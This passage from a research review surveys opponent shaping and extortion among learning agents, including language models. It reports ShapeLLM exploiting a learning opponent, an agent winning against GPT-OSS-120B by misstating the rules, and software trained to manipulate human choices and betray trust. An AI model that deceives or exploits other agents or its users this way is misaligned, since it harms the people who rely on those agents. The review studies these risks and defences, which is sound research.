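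The extortioners earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs did. Cooperating 10% less with the harsher extortioner cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and cost the extortioner 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that selfish learning cannot explain how people played when fairness and payoff conflicted.

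That resistance weakened in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016). The experiment used the same harsh extortioner with 256 students, but varied the number of rounds and whether students knew they were playing a computer. When students played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a computer, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program averaged 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the final 60 rounds, the extortioner earned 3.13 points a round, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Extortion did no better than generosity in the other three conditions, where the game was shorter, students didn't know they were playing a computer, or both.

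The students seem to have minded unfairness less when it came from a machine. They also needed time to work out the program's strategy, because its moves are partly random. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* gives some support to the second explanation. It found that, in a different game, extorters who cooperated often enough got more cooperation when the other player could see the probabilities they had chosen.

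### Whether people could be the naive learners

These results are relevant to the worry that people could end up in the naive learner's position when they deal with AI systems. People who use an AI system every day usually know that it is a machine and have plenty of time to learn how it responds, which are the two conditions under which students gave in. A system that behaves the same way towards millions of users also doesn't change when one of them refuses, so refusing leaves that person worse off and achieves nothing. Extortion is also more likely to succeed between separate populations, such as AI systems and their users.

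There is also some direct evidence that software can learn to steer people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people learn in simple games, then trained agents to influence that network. The agents' methods also worked on real people. In a game about trust, an agent trained for profit gained people's trust and then betrayed it, while one trained for fairness led people towards equal outcomes.

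But all of these experiments used small games with few possible moves, and the participants couldn't leave. A customer who gets a bad deal can often go to a competitor, complain publicly or ask a regulator to step in. Extortion is more worrying where people lack such options. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that people also readily extort each other once one has more strategic power.

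M-FOS and Shaper also practised on thousands of simulated learners that started from scratch each time. An agent can't reset people this way, so to learn to shape them it would have to practise on a model of them or learn from many users at once, as a large company could. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists as an open question whether M-FOS could shape people.

The argument is plausible for long dealings with a system that people can't easily avoid, but nobody has yet shown a learning shaper extorting people in ordinary life. Resistance may also work better than it looks to a single user, because although the system may be fixed from day to day, its developer can retrain it and will have a reason to do so if enough people refuse and the system earns less.

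## Language-model agents that shape each other during training

The shapers in the last two sections were small neural networks built to play games. A language model has already learned from human writing and can read a game's rules. Its developers have usually trained it to be helpful, so it may well start out cooperative. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested whether one language model could shape another that was still learning.

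### How ShapeLLM works

Their method, ShapeLLM, follows the same plan as M-FOS and Shaper. Shaper kept its memory of earlier episodes in a recurrent network. Most language models are transformers, which lack this kind of memory, so ShapeLLM puts it in the prompt instead. Before each move, the shaper's prompt lists the payoffs, the outcome of the previous round and a running count of all earlier outcomes, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The shaper must answer with a single token (the unit of text a language model writes), the letter for one of the two actions. Any other answer brings a penalty and does not count as a move.

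The opponent is a naive learner that starts from the same language model, but its prompt contains only the payoffs and the previous round. Training consists of repeated trials:

1. The two agents play an episode of 20 rounds, in five parallel copies of the game.
2. The opponent updates its weights to earn more per episode.
3. After five episodes, the shaper updates its own weights to earn more over the whole trial, and its count of outcomes goes back to zero.

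Like M-FOS, the shaper can therefore accept early losses for later gains. It has no access to the opponent's weights or learning rule. M-FOS trained against a new opponent every 100 steps, but Segura and colleagues don't describe resetting the opponent, so their shaper apparently learned to exploit one opponent while that opponent was also learning.

They used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters, and five random seeds per game (ten for the naive pairs in Chicken). After training, each pair played 100 games:

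| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent | Opponent's security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |

In matching pennies, the shaper won about 99.5% of rounds. In Chicken, each player lost 5 points in a crash, and if one drove straight while the other swerved, the first got 3 points and the second got 1. Naive pairs always ended up with one player giving way, but it could be either one. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, so its opponent learned to give way.

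### Why the victim did worse than under extortion

The prisoner's dilemma here has the same payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0) as the earlier extortion examples. In those examples, the opponent never got less than 1, and even the harshest extortioner could get at most about 3.67. ShapeLLM got 3.96 and left its opponent with 0.10. These scores imply that the opponent cooperated while the shaper defected in about 97% of rounds.

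The opponent could have earned at least 1 in every round by defecting, ten times what it got. The shaper brought it to this position in three phases. The shaper first cooperated at a high rate and cut that rate sharply. It then held the rate steady, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally withdrew most of its remaining cooperation gradually.

Segura and colleagues don't explain why the opponent failed to escape in the last phase. One plausible reason is that a reinforcement learner finds out what an action earns only by trying it, and by then the opponent hardly ever defected. The final scores also come from games played after both agents had stopped learning, so they don't show how long the opponent would have kept cooperating if training had continued.

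### Extra information, starting policies and prompts

The shaper's prompt contained more information than its opponent's, which might alone explain its success. To check this, Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma both players still ended up with 1.00, and in matching pennies both stayed close to zero. In Chicken the better-informed player got 2.60 to the other's 1.38, but this pair had started with a bias. In 40% of the opening rounds, the better-informed player was already driving straight while the other swerved. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's actions, the bias reversed, and the better-informed player got 1.00 to the other's 3.00. A shaper still got 2.99 against an opponent with those same letters.

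So extra information within an episode is not enough. But the better-informed learner still lost its count after each episode and updated as often as its opponent. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the shaper's success came from remembering earlier episodes and how much from planning over a longer period.

The researchers also used the choice of letters to vary how cooperative the opponents were at the start. They tried all 325 pairs of capital letters as names for the actions and found opponents that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. They then trained a new shaper against each. Starting out cooperative did not protect an opponent. The shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99, while the most cooperative opponent ended up with 0.01 and the least cooperative with 0.07. That difference is small, but the shapers also withdrew their cooperation faster from the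 more cooperative opponents.

Changing the prompt made more difference. When the prompt showed the payoffs in a table, the shaper's average in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the opponent's rose to 0.53, still well below 1.

In all these tests, the shaper faced only the opponent it had trained with, so we don't know whether a trained shaper could exploit an opponent it hadn't trained with. The researchers also tuned the shaper's learning rate and some other settings for each game and opponent, and an attacker outside the laboratory might not get as many attempts at tuning.

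### Shaping that helped both players

In the stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hares, so the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. The shaper optimized only its own payoff, but in this game that also raised the other player's.

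In the prisoner's dilemma, Segura and colleagues had to raise the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, leaving the opponent's payoffs unchanged. Two naive learners still ended in mutual defection under these rewards, earning 1 each. The shaper brought about mutual cooperation in every run, earning 5.88 while the opponent earned 2.86. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, but then its best strategy would be to cooperate even with an opponent that always defects.

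The October 2025 version of the work covers one small model, one-token moves, and two-player, two-action games. Larger models might be better at shaping or harder to shape. Agents that can talk might make promises or threats before they move.

### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

In these games, a shaper can exploit a naive learner, and two naive learners tend to defect against each other. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied this mutual defection in several larger open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, then looked for a training method that would address both problems.

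The agents played three games of ten rounds each. One is the prisoner's dilemma, with a payoff of 5 instead of 4 for defecting alone. This game probably appears in the models' training data, so the prompt left out its name and called the actions A and B. In the other two games, players divide goods that they value differently.

The simplest of these games is Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins, and each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. The players each send one message, then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. The players then see each other's hands and requests, so a player who lied may be punished by the other in the next round.

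If both players ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. In the long run, each player has the winning hand half the time, so each averages 27.5 points. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100 points, and each player averages 50. The remaining game, Split No-Comm, works in much the same way with hats, books and balls, but the values are public and the players can't talk.

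Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train copies of each model against each other as naive learners. Every model became greedy in every game, though nobody had set out to train a greedy model. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started out more cooperative and lost that cooperation during training. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands truthfully but still ask for all the coins.

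### The Advantage Alignment rule

LOLA might seem to be the obvious remedy, but its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a cheaper rule from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each move a credit, then makes moves with positive credit more likely and moves with negative credit less likely. Advantage Alignment changes only the credit. For the agent's move in round *t*, it is

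credit = *A*₁(*t*) + βγ · *A*₂(*t*) · [γ*A*₁(*t* − 1) + γ²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …].

- *A*₁(*t*) is the agent's advantage, meaning how much more it earned from round *t* onwards than it did in comparable games. Ordinary training uses this term alone.
- *A*₂(*t*) is the other agent's advantage from the same round onwards.
- The bracket adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds. The discount γ is below 1, so older rounds count for less.
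- β sets the strength of the added term. If it is zero, the rule is the same as ordinary training.

Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent cooperates at a cost to itself, so *A*₁(*t*) is −0.5, and this benefits the other agent, so *A*₂(*t*) is 2. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was also 2, and there were no earlier rounds, the bracket is 1.8 and the credit is

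−0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 1.12.

Training therefore makes cooperation more likely after a good round. If the previous advantage was −2, perhaps because the other agent defected, the bracket is −1.8 and the credit is −2.12, so training makes cooperation less likely after a bad round. Under ordinary training, the credit would be −0.5 in both cases.

The added term works as shaping because it rests on the assumption that the other agent chooses an action more often when it expects a higher return from it. Treating the other agent well now raises the eventual return on its actions from a few rounds ago. The shaping agent should therefore treat the other agent well if those rounds went well for the shaping agent, and badly if they went badly. The result resembles tit-for-tat, although the formula has no explicit terms for cooperation or defection.

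When β was too large, agents could increase the added term by making their own advantages negative, which defeats the term's purpose. The researchers chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed in each game. They also had agents play half of their training games against older versions of themselves. Without this, the average score in Split No-Comm fell from about 111 to 83, roughly the score of two greedy players.

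### How the trained agents fared against greedy ones

Piche and colleagues trained eight copies of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, each with a different random seed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with themselves and with unconditional cooperators. Against constant defectors, they lost the opening round and then defected too. Over ten rounds, this scores only 0.1 points a round less than defecting from the start.

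The averages in the other two games were as follows, with the score of the first agent named given first:

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
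| Advantage Alignment agent and unconditional cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Greedy agents still did slightly better than the Advantage Alignment agents, but they gained far less from them than from unconditional cooperators. However, the last row shows the trained agents taking some advantage of unconditional cooperators, who never retaliate. Advantage Alignment teaches an agent to respond to how others treat it, and these partners treat it well whatever it does.

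Results varied a good deal from run to run. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended up greedy, so the other six must have averaged about 46 points with themselves, close to the maximum of 50. When the researchers tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and the model began writing malformed answers. Advantage Alignment took no more computing time than ordinary training (about 48 hours on one processor for a run of Trust-and-Split), but a developer would have to check each run and discard some.

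### Agents trained to exploit a fixed model

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit particular opponents, much as Wang, Gleave and colleagues had done with KataGo. Their first target was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, with its weights frozen and its reasoning effort set to low. After about 50 training steps, the seven-billion-parameter agent was beating it at Trust-and-Split. Some of its wins came from misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, had the same result. Models that reason for longer might not accept the false claim.

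The new agents found no such advantage against frozen Advantage Alignment agents and learned to cooperate. This is the best evidence for the method, because the new agents were rewarded for exploiting any weakness. But they were ordinary gradient learners, and the KataGo experiments are a reason to be careful about defences that have survived only one kind of attack. The claim that cooperation is the best response also has a small gap. Against tit-for-tat in a game of exactly ten rounds, a player does better by defecting in the last round, when it can no longer be punished. The new agents either did not find this strategy or gained too little from it to matter.

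More importantly for shaping, the target was frozen, so the test measured whether its finished strategy could be exploited, not whether a shaper could push an agent toward a worse strategy while it was still learning. ShapeLLM's victim, by contrast, updated its weights throughout training. Piche and colleagues discuss ShapeLLM but did not test their agents against it, so it is unclear how an Advantage Alignment agent would fare against a shaper if it kept learning.

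Keeping the agent learning by the same rule would be hard anyway, because the credit includes the other agent's advantage. That advantage is easy to calculate when one developer trains copies of a model together, but a competitor's agent would not normally reveal its rewards. A developer could freeze the agent before release, or return to ordinary training and risk making it greedy again. Lee and colleagues' learned update rule avoids this problem. They also trained it against exploiters, adding new ones in each of six rounds, but it has not been scaled to language models.

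The formula has another limit with more than two agents. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulation in which companies and investors decide how much to spend on slowing climate change. They first made climate spending 70 times as effective to turn the simulation into a real dilemma. Their version of the formula, which multiplies the sum of all the other agents' advantages by the agent's own past advantages, then achieved more total wealth than ordinary reinforcement learning. But because this multiplier is the same for every other agent, the added term cannot reward the companies that helped while punishing those that did not.

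### Larger models, conversation and memory

*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) suggests that greater ability does not automatically make a language model good at this kind of strategy. Language models played a hide-and-seek game against an opponent that models how other agents learn. Their payoffs did not rise steadily with model size or reasoning effort. Training against this sort of opponent helped in familiar matches, but against GPT-5.4 one trained model scored +1.9 as the seeker and −14.7 as the hider.

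Conversation seems to present a similar difficulty. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports that language models in negotiations worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but did not reliably use it to get a better deal, perhaps only because nobody had trained them to. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains models of several sizes to take account of their influence on the other player in word games. The agent that lied to GPT-OSS-120B about scissors had also learned to use conversation, just because doing so increased its reward.

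More memory can reduce cooperation even if no weights change. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models through four games of 500 rounds and found that a longer record of past play reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The models' written reasoning showed less concern for the future rather than more suspicion.

### Which deployed agents could be shaped this way

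ShapeLLM works by changing what its opponent learns, so the risk depends on whether an agent's weights change in response to its interactions with other agents. Developers generally release a language model with fixed weights and later replace it with a new version. Between releases, an outsider can look for the model's weaknesses but cannot change its weights. Segura and colleagues are concerned about agents that train on data from their own interactions, such as language models that learn continually.

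Even for those agents, the experiment was about as favourable to the shaper as it could be, because the victim learned from only one opponent and updated after every 20-round episode. A developer that retrains a model every few months on records from many thousands of customers gives each customer much less influence, and can remove suspicious records before training. A company that keeps training a purchasing agent on its negotiations with one large supplier would be much closer to the experiment. The supplier's agent would observe the effect of each update in the next negotiation, and the supplier would have a continuing incentive to make the purchasing agent more generous.

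That company could protect itself by training the agent only on simulated suppliers, or by comparing each new version with an older one before using it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple comparison of the victim's payoff, 0.10, with the minimum it could have guaranteed itself, 1, would have exposed the shaping. In real negotiations that minimum is usually harder to calculate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents that adapt only within an episode can also be extorted, so fixing an agent's weights does not fully protect it.

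## Agents that adapt in context, and training in mixed populations

A model with frozen weights can still adapt within an episode. Most modern models take a sequence as input, such as the moves of a game so far, and their behaviour can change as the sequence grows. For example, a model may cooperate with opponents who have reciprocated and defect against those who haven't. This is in-context learning, and it is a learning rule even without weight updates.

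In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against five kinds of fixed opponent. Its prompt showed the last ten rounds but did not name the game or the opponent's strategy. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the researchers tracked the model's beliefs after each sentence of its written reasoning. Once the model had settled on the right description of the opponent, it became much more likely to defect, which is the best response to an unconditional cooperator.

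Adapting in this way also makes a model predictable. An extortioner can make cooperation barely worthwhile and still expect the model to adapt by cooperating.

Freezing the weights limits the damage because whatever the model learned in context disappears when the episode ends, so a shaper can't push it a little further each episode, the way ShapeLLM did with its victim. But the model starts every episode from the same state, so an attacker with a copy can practise on an identical learner thousands of times.

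### Extorting a frozen learner

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) showed that this kind of extortion works and can lead to cooperation. The learning agents were small recurrent networks that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2, so each player gained 1 point from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, which consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had.

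The researchers trained agents with either A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, or their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including both players' moves and the agent's rewards. To choose a move, a PPI agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the moves that lead to higher rewards. Over ten random seeds, learning agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other.

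To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within each game and then through changes to their weights.
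4. They combined these pressures in the mixed pool. The fixed strategies keep every agent adaptive, which leaves it open to extortion by other learners, and the attempts at mutual extortion end in cooperation.

The third step is possible because extortion, though meant to benefit the extortioner, has to make cooperating worthwhile for the victim. With these payoffs, the extortioner's chance of cooperating must be more than 50 percentage points higher after the victim cooperates than after the victim defects. When two extortioners meet, each faces an opponent that rewards cooperation this way, so each can raise its own payoff by cooperating more.

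The evidence for the separate steps is stronger for PPI than for A2C. In the second step, the new PPI agent earned about 0.9 points a round, more than its opponent but slightly less than the 1 point it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. The new A2C agent earned about 1.25 against its own frozen opponent. Weis and colleagues could not tell whether A2C had found a better way to exploit its opponent or just had an easier opponent. The irregular course of those games suggested a complex adversarial strategy, perhaps closer to the loops that beat KataGo than to ordinary extortion. In the third step, which they ran with five seeds for A2C, some pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection.

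Two further tests ended in mutual defection. In one, the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so the agents had no reason to learn to adapt. For PPI, they also prepared the network with random moves instead of the original games, so this test changed two things at once. In the other, they kept the mixed pool but told each agent at the start whom it was playing, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy. The agent then didn't need to infer anything from its opponent's moves, so other learners had much less to influence.

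In practice, an agent often has some idea of whom it is dealing with, from a company's name or a model's writing style. This mechanism depends on the agent not knowing, which may be hard to maintain outside a laboratory.

### Learning-aware policy gradients

The idea that mutual extortion leads to cooperation comes from Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their "learning-aware" agents are shapers that remember a long series of episodes, while naive opponents update their weights between episodes. In a prisoner's dilemma with exactly calculated gradients, a shaper learned to extort naive learners even if it started out always defecting. Two shapers that had learned extortion then learned to cooperate with each other. Mixed groups of shapers and naive learners reached cooperation, but groups of only shapers stayed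 in mutual defection.

Shapers on their own fail because each one updates its weights only after a whole series of episodes. During the series, a shaper never sees another agent's weights change in response to its actions, so it gets no evidence that defecting now will make others less cooperative later, or that reciprocating will make them more cooperative.

This account also explains why LOLA can get worse when it looks further ahead. LOLA predicts the updates of an imaginary naive learner that starts with the real opponent's parameters. After one or two predicted updates, the imaginary learner still resembles the real opponent, so LOLA is in effect responding to a fellow shaper as well as shaping a naive learner. After 20 updates, it no longer resembles the real opponent. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA agents that looked 20 updates ahead each tried to extort the other,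 and both earned little. Adding the ordinary gradient, which responds to the opponent's current policy, improved their results.

For larger problems, the researchers developed a training method called COALA-PG, which changes how a shaper assigns credit to its moves. A naive learner usually plays a batch of *B* games at once and then makes one update based on all of them. A shaper's move in one game can therefore affect later episodes in every game. An ordinary policy gradient misses most of this effect, because it gives the move

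credit = (1/*B*) × (rest of this episode in the same game + later episodes in the same game).

COALA-PG instead uses

credit = (1/*B*) × (rest of this episode in the same game + later episodes in all *B* games).

Suppose there are 16 games, and a generous move lowers the shaper's immediate reward by 1. The move also changes the naive learner's next update, which raises the shaper's later reward by 0.1 in every game. The ordinary credit for the move is (−1 + 0.1)/16, or about −0.06, so training discourages it, whereas the COALA-PG credit is (−1 + 1.6)/16, or about 0.04, so training encourages it. Unlike LOLA, COALA-PG needs no second derivatives or explicit model of the opponent's learning rule.

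In the prisoner's dilemma, shapers trained with COALA-PG extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. The same networks learned to defect when Meulemans and colleagues trained them with the ordinary gradient or with M-FOS's gradient rule, which gives the current episode too much weight. They also learned to defect under COALA-PG if the pool contained no naive learners.

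The harder test was CleanUp-lite, in which cooperation takes a sequence of actions instead of a single move. Two players move along a strip of three cells, with an orchard at one end and a river at the other. Each apple is worth a point, but apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Players can't pick apples while they clean, so each would prefer the other to clean. Either player can also "zap" the other, freezing it for three steps.

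Shapers trained by the two older methods left all the cleaning to the naive learner. COALA-PG shapers did some of it themselves, though less than the naive learner did, and more apples grew. The shaper's reward was about 60% higher than with the older methods, and the naive learner's was about 40% higher.

COALA-PG shapers trained in a mixed pool spent 38% of their time cleaning and 5% zapping, compared with 17% and 7% for a shaper that faced only naive learners. This comparison is fairly loose, because a series lasted 5 episodes in the mixed pool and 100 with only naive learners. The mixed pool's naive learners also started as copies of the current shapers, since untrained learners would have learned too slowly.

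### How much mixing it takes, and who pays for it

These results are the strongest evidence that differences between learners can help, since cooperation failed when the pool was uniform. But they don't show how much difference is needed. Naive learners made up 75% of the opponents in Meulemans and colleagues' mixed pools, and fixed strategies made up 50% in Weis and colleagues'. Both teams compared their mixture with a pool that had no such opponents, and neither reported the minimum share needed for cooperation.

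Two results from Lee and colleagues suggest that the share of naive learners can fall to zero under some conditions. They retrained M-FOS with its original schedule, in which other M-FOS agents gradually replace the naive learners. The last update against naive learners came between updates 619 and 650 of 1,024. At the end, two M-FOS agents still scored 2.99 a round each, compared with 3 for full cooperation. Naive learners may be needed to start cooperation but not to maintain it.

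The researchers also trained a version of their own learned update rule entirely against copies of itself, with no naive learners. It reached full cooperation within about ten matches. But training credited each copy with the average of both copies' payoffs, which in effect gave them a common goal. A developer can average payoffs this way among its own agents, but two competing firms would have to agree to it.

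A learning rule can cooperate with some agents while exploiting naive learners. The main version of Lee and colleagues' rule initially trained with a mix of 40% copies of itself, 40% naive learners and 20% fixed strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it averaged 3.96 a round against a naive learner, which averaged 0.90. The naive learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 a round by always defecting.

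During training, only simulated opponents bear this loss. But the trained agent can still exploit simpler learning agents after release, which would harm the people who rely on them. Weis and colleagues' agents showed a similar pattern partway through training, when they defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not behave like tit-for-tat. Mixed training therefore seems to produce cooperation with opponents that can retaliate, but not necessarily with others. CleanUp-lite is a partial exception, because the naive learner there did better than it would have with a less capable shaper.

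### Opponents from outside the pool

An agent trained with a variety of other agents should be better prepared for unfamiliar ones than an agent trained only with copies of itself. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because neither Weis and colleagues nor Meulemans and colleagues reported introducing a new kind of learner after training.

Lee and colleagues' tournament comes closest to such a test, although their rule differs from both of those methods. These are the average payoffs per round over 50 matches:

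| Opponent | Lee and colleagues' rule | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, including ones from other training runs | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA with a fitted model of its opponent | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| Shaper | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| POLA with a fitted model of its opponent | 1.28 | 1.48 |

The rule cooperated with copies from separate training runs, so it had not just learned to recognise itself. Most of that cooperation remained against LOLA. Against the other shapers, payoffs were at best about halfway between the 1 point of mutual defection and the 3 points of full cooperation, and otherwise much closer to 1. The rule still had the highest average score in the tournament, so it scored well against unfamiliar opponents even though its cooperation did not carry over to shapers other than LOLA.

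The theory behind PPI does not fill this gap. Weis and colleagues proved that, under fairly standard assumptions, PPI has resting points where no small change to an agent's network would improve its predictions of the games it plays. If the predictions are perfect, each agent is also playing a best response to what it expects. However, the expectations only have to be right about moves the players actually make. Two agents that always defect, each wrongly expecting the worst possible payoff from cooperating, would meet this condition. The theorem therefore does not favour cooperation. It also gives no assurance about play against an outsider whose moves lead to unfamiliar situations, which are a weakness of Go programs trained by self-play too.

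Lee and colleagues tried to replicate this work by rebuilding COALA-PG from its description, since no code had been released. Their version learned to exploit naive learners faster than the original had, but it did not reproduce cooperation in the mixed pool. It scored 0.035 on their measure of how much of the original result they had recovered, where the pass mark was 0.5. A second attempt, with a training setting closer to the original, also failed.

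The reconstruction may be at fault. The same team also failed to reproduce the prisoner's dilemma result for Advantage Alignment in any of six runs, although that method had worked for Piche and colleagues on language models. Results in this field seem to depend on details that are easy to get wrong. Until someone reproduces the mixed-pool result, it is weaker evidence than the extortion of naive learners, which several teams have found with different methods. Nobody appears to have independently replicated Weis and colleagues' experiments in published work either.

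### From small networks to language models

Weis and colleagues' networks had a memory of 128 numbers and played one game with two possible moves. Their results show that the mechanism can work without special methods for modelling how others learn, but not that it would be strong in a language model, which starts with habits learned from human writing and can talk to its opponent. No published experiment appears to have taken large language models through all four steps, although there is evidence on parts of the process.

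Language models adapt in context, and an opponent can exploit them while their weights are frozen. Piche and colleagues' small agent exploited GPT-OSS-120B in this way, but partly by misstating the rules, so the result is not clear evidence that an agent can extort a model through its adaptation.

They also tested whether a modest amount of variety is enough. They removed the shaping term from Advantage Alignment but still trained the agents against both current and older versions of themselves. The agents became greedy in all three runs of each game, and in the prisoner's dilemma they earned exactly the payoff of mutual defection. The older versions came from the same training run and were probably too similar to the current agent to give it much reason to adapt. Weis and colleagues' fixed strategies, by contrast, covered every possible response to the previous round.

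*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) examined how newcomers affect groups of language models that had no special training for the task. Adding agents that persistently defected lowered the cooperation rate over five rounds from 95.4% to 83.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7. These rates include the newcomers' moves, so their own defections account for part of the drop. The gap lasted through all five rounds, but five rounds are too few to tell whether the other agents would eventually have contained the defectors or followed them.

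Longer experience does not reliably help. Liu and colleagues found that a longer record of past play often made language models less cooperative. They also mixed agents with different memories in a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund, replacing agents that saw the last 2 rounds with agents that saw the last 80. Even when two long-memory agents outnumbered it, the remaining short-memory agent was the most forgiving and kept trying to sustain cooperation. The differences between these agents came from the length of their memory.

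## No-regret learners against a strategic opponent

None of the agents trained in mixed populations came with a guarantee about opponents from outside the population. No-regret learners, an older family of algorithms, are guaranteed to earn nearly as much per round in the long run as their best single action would have earned, whatever the opponent does. But an opponent who knows it is facing such an algorithm can sometimes exploit the rule the algorithm follows.

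### What external regret measures

At the end of a repeated game, a learner can look back at the opponent's moves and ask which single action would have done best against them. Its external regret is

(total payoff of the best single action) − (total payoff the learner actually got),

with the opponent's moves held fixed. An algorithm is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round shrinks to zero.

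The obvious way to achieve this is to play whichever action has earned the most so far, a rule called follow the leader. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that this rule fails badly against an opponent who can predict the learner's next action. The opponent can make that action worth 0 and every other action worth 1. The learner then earns nothing, as it would under any rule without randomness, even though at least one action would have earned a point in half of the rounds or more.

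Exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights, is a randomised version of the same idea. It plays each action with a probability proportional to

(1 + ε)^(*U*/*h*),

where *U* is the action's total payoff so far, *h* is the range of possible payoffs and ε is the learning rate. Actions that have done well become more likely, but no action becomes certain. With *k* actions, *n* rounds and a suitable learning rate, the expected regret per round is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*). For three actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, this is about 0.13 after 1,000 rounds and 0.013 after 100,000.

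This bound also guarantees a no-regret learner nearly its security level, because some single action earns at least that level against whatever mix of moves the opponent has played. Chang and Kaelbling's decoy strategy in matching pennies could not have kept winning against such a learner.

The weakness of external regret is that it is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed. This is why low-regret algorithms fail to cooperate with tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. A learner that cooperates for 1,000 rounds earns 3,000 points, but constant defection would have earned 4,000 against the same 1,000 acts of cooperation. The learner's external regret is therefore 1,000, even though tit-for-tat would have responded to defection by defecting.

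If a no-regret learner chooses between cooperating and defecting in each round, an extortioner can't get it to keep cooperating, because every act of cooperation adds a point of regret. This protects the learner from extortion, but it also prevents the learner from sustaining cooperation.

### The Stackelberg value

The theory calls the strategic player the optimizer. The optimizer's simplest plan against a learner is to commit to one strategy and wait for the learner to find the best response. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer can earn per round this way. The strategy may be a random mixture, and if several responses are equally good for the learner, the definition assumes the learner picks the one that is best for the optimizer. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, the optimizer commits to daring, the learner yields, and the Stackelberg value is 4.

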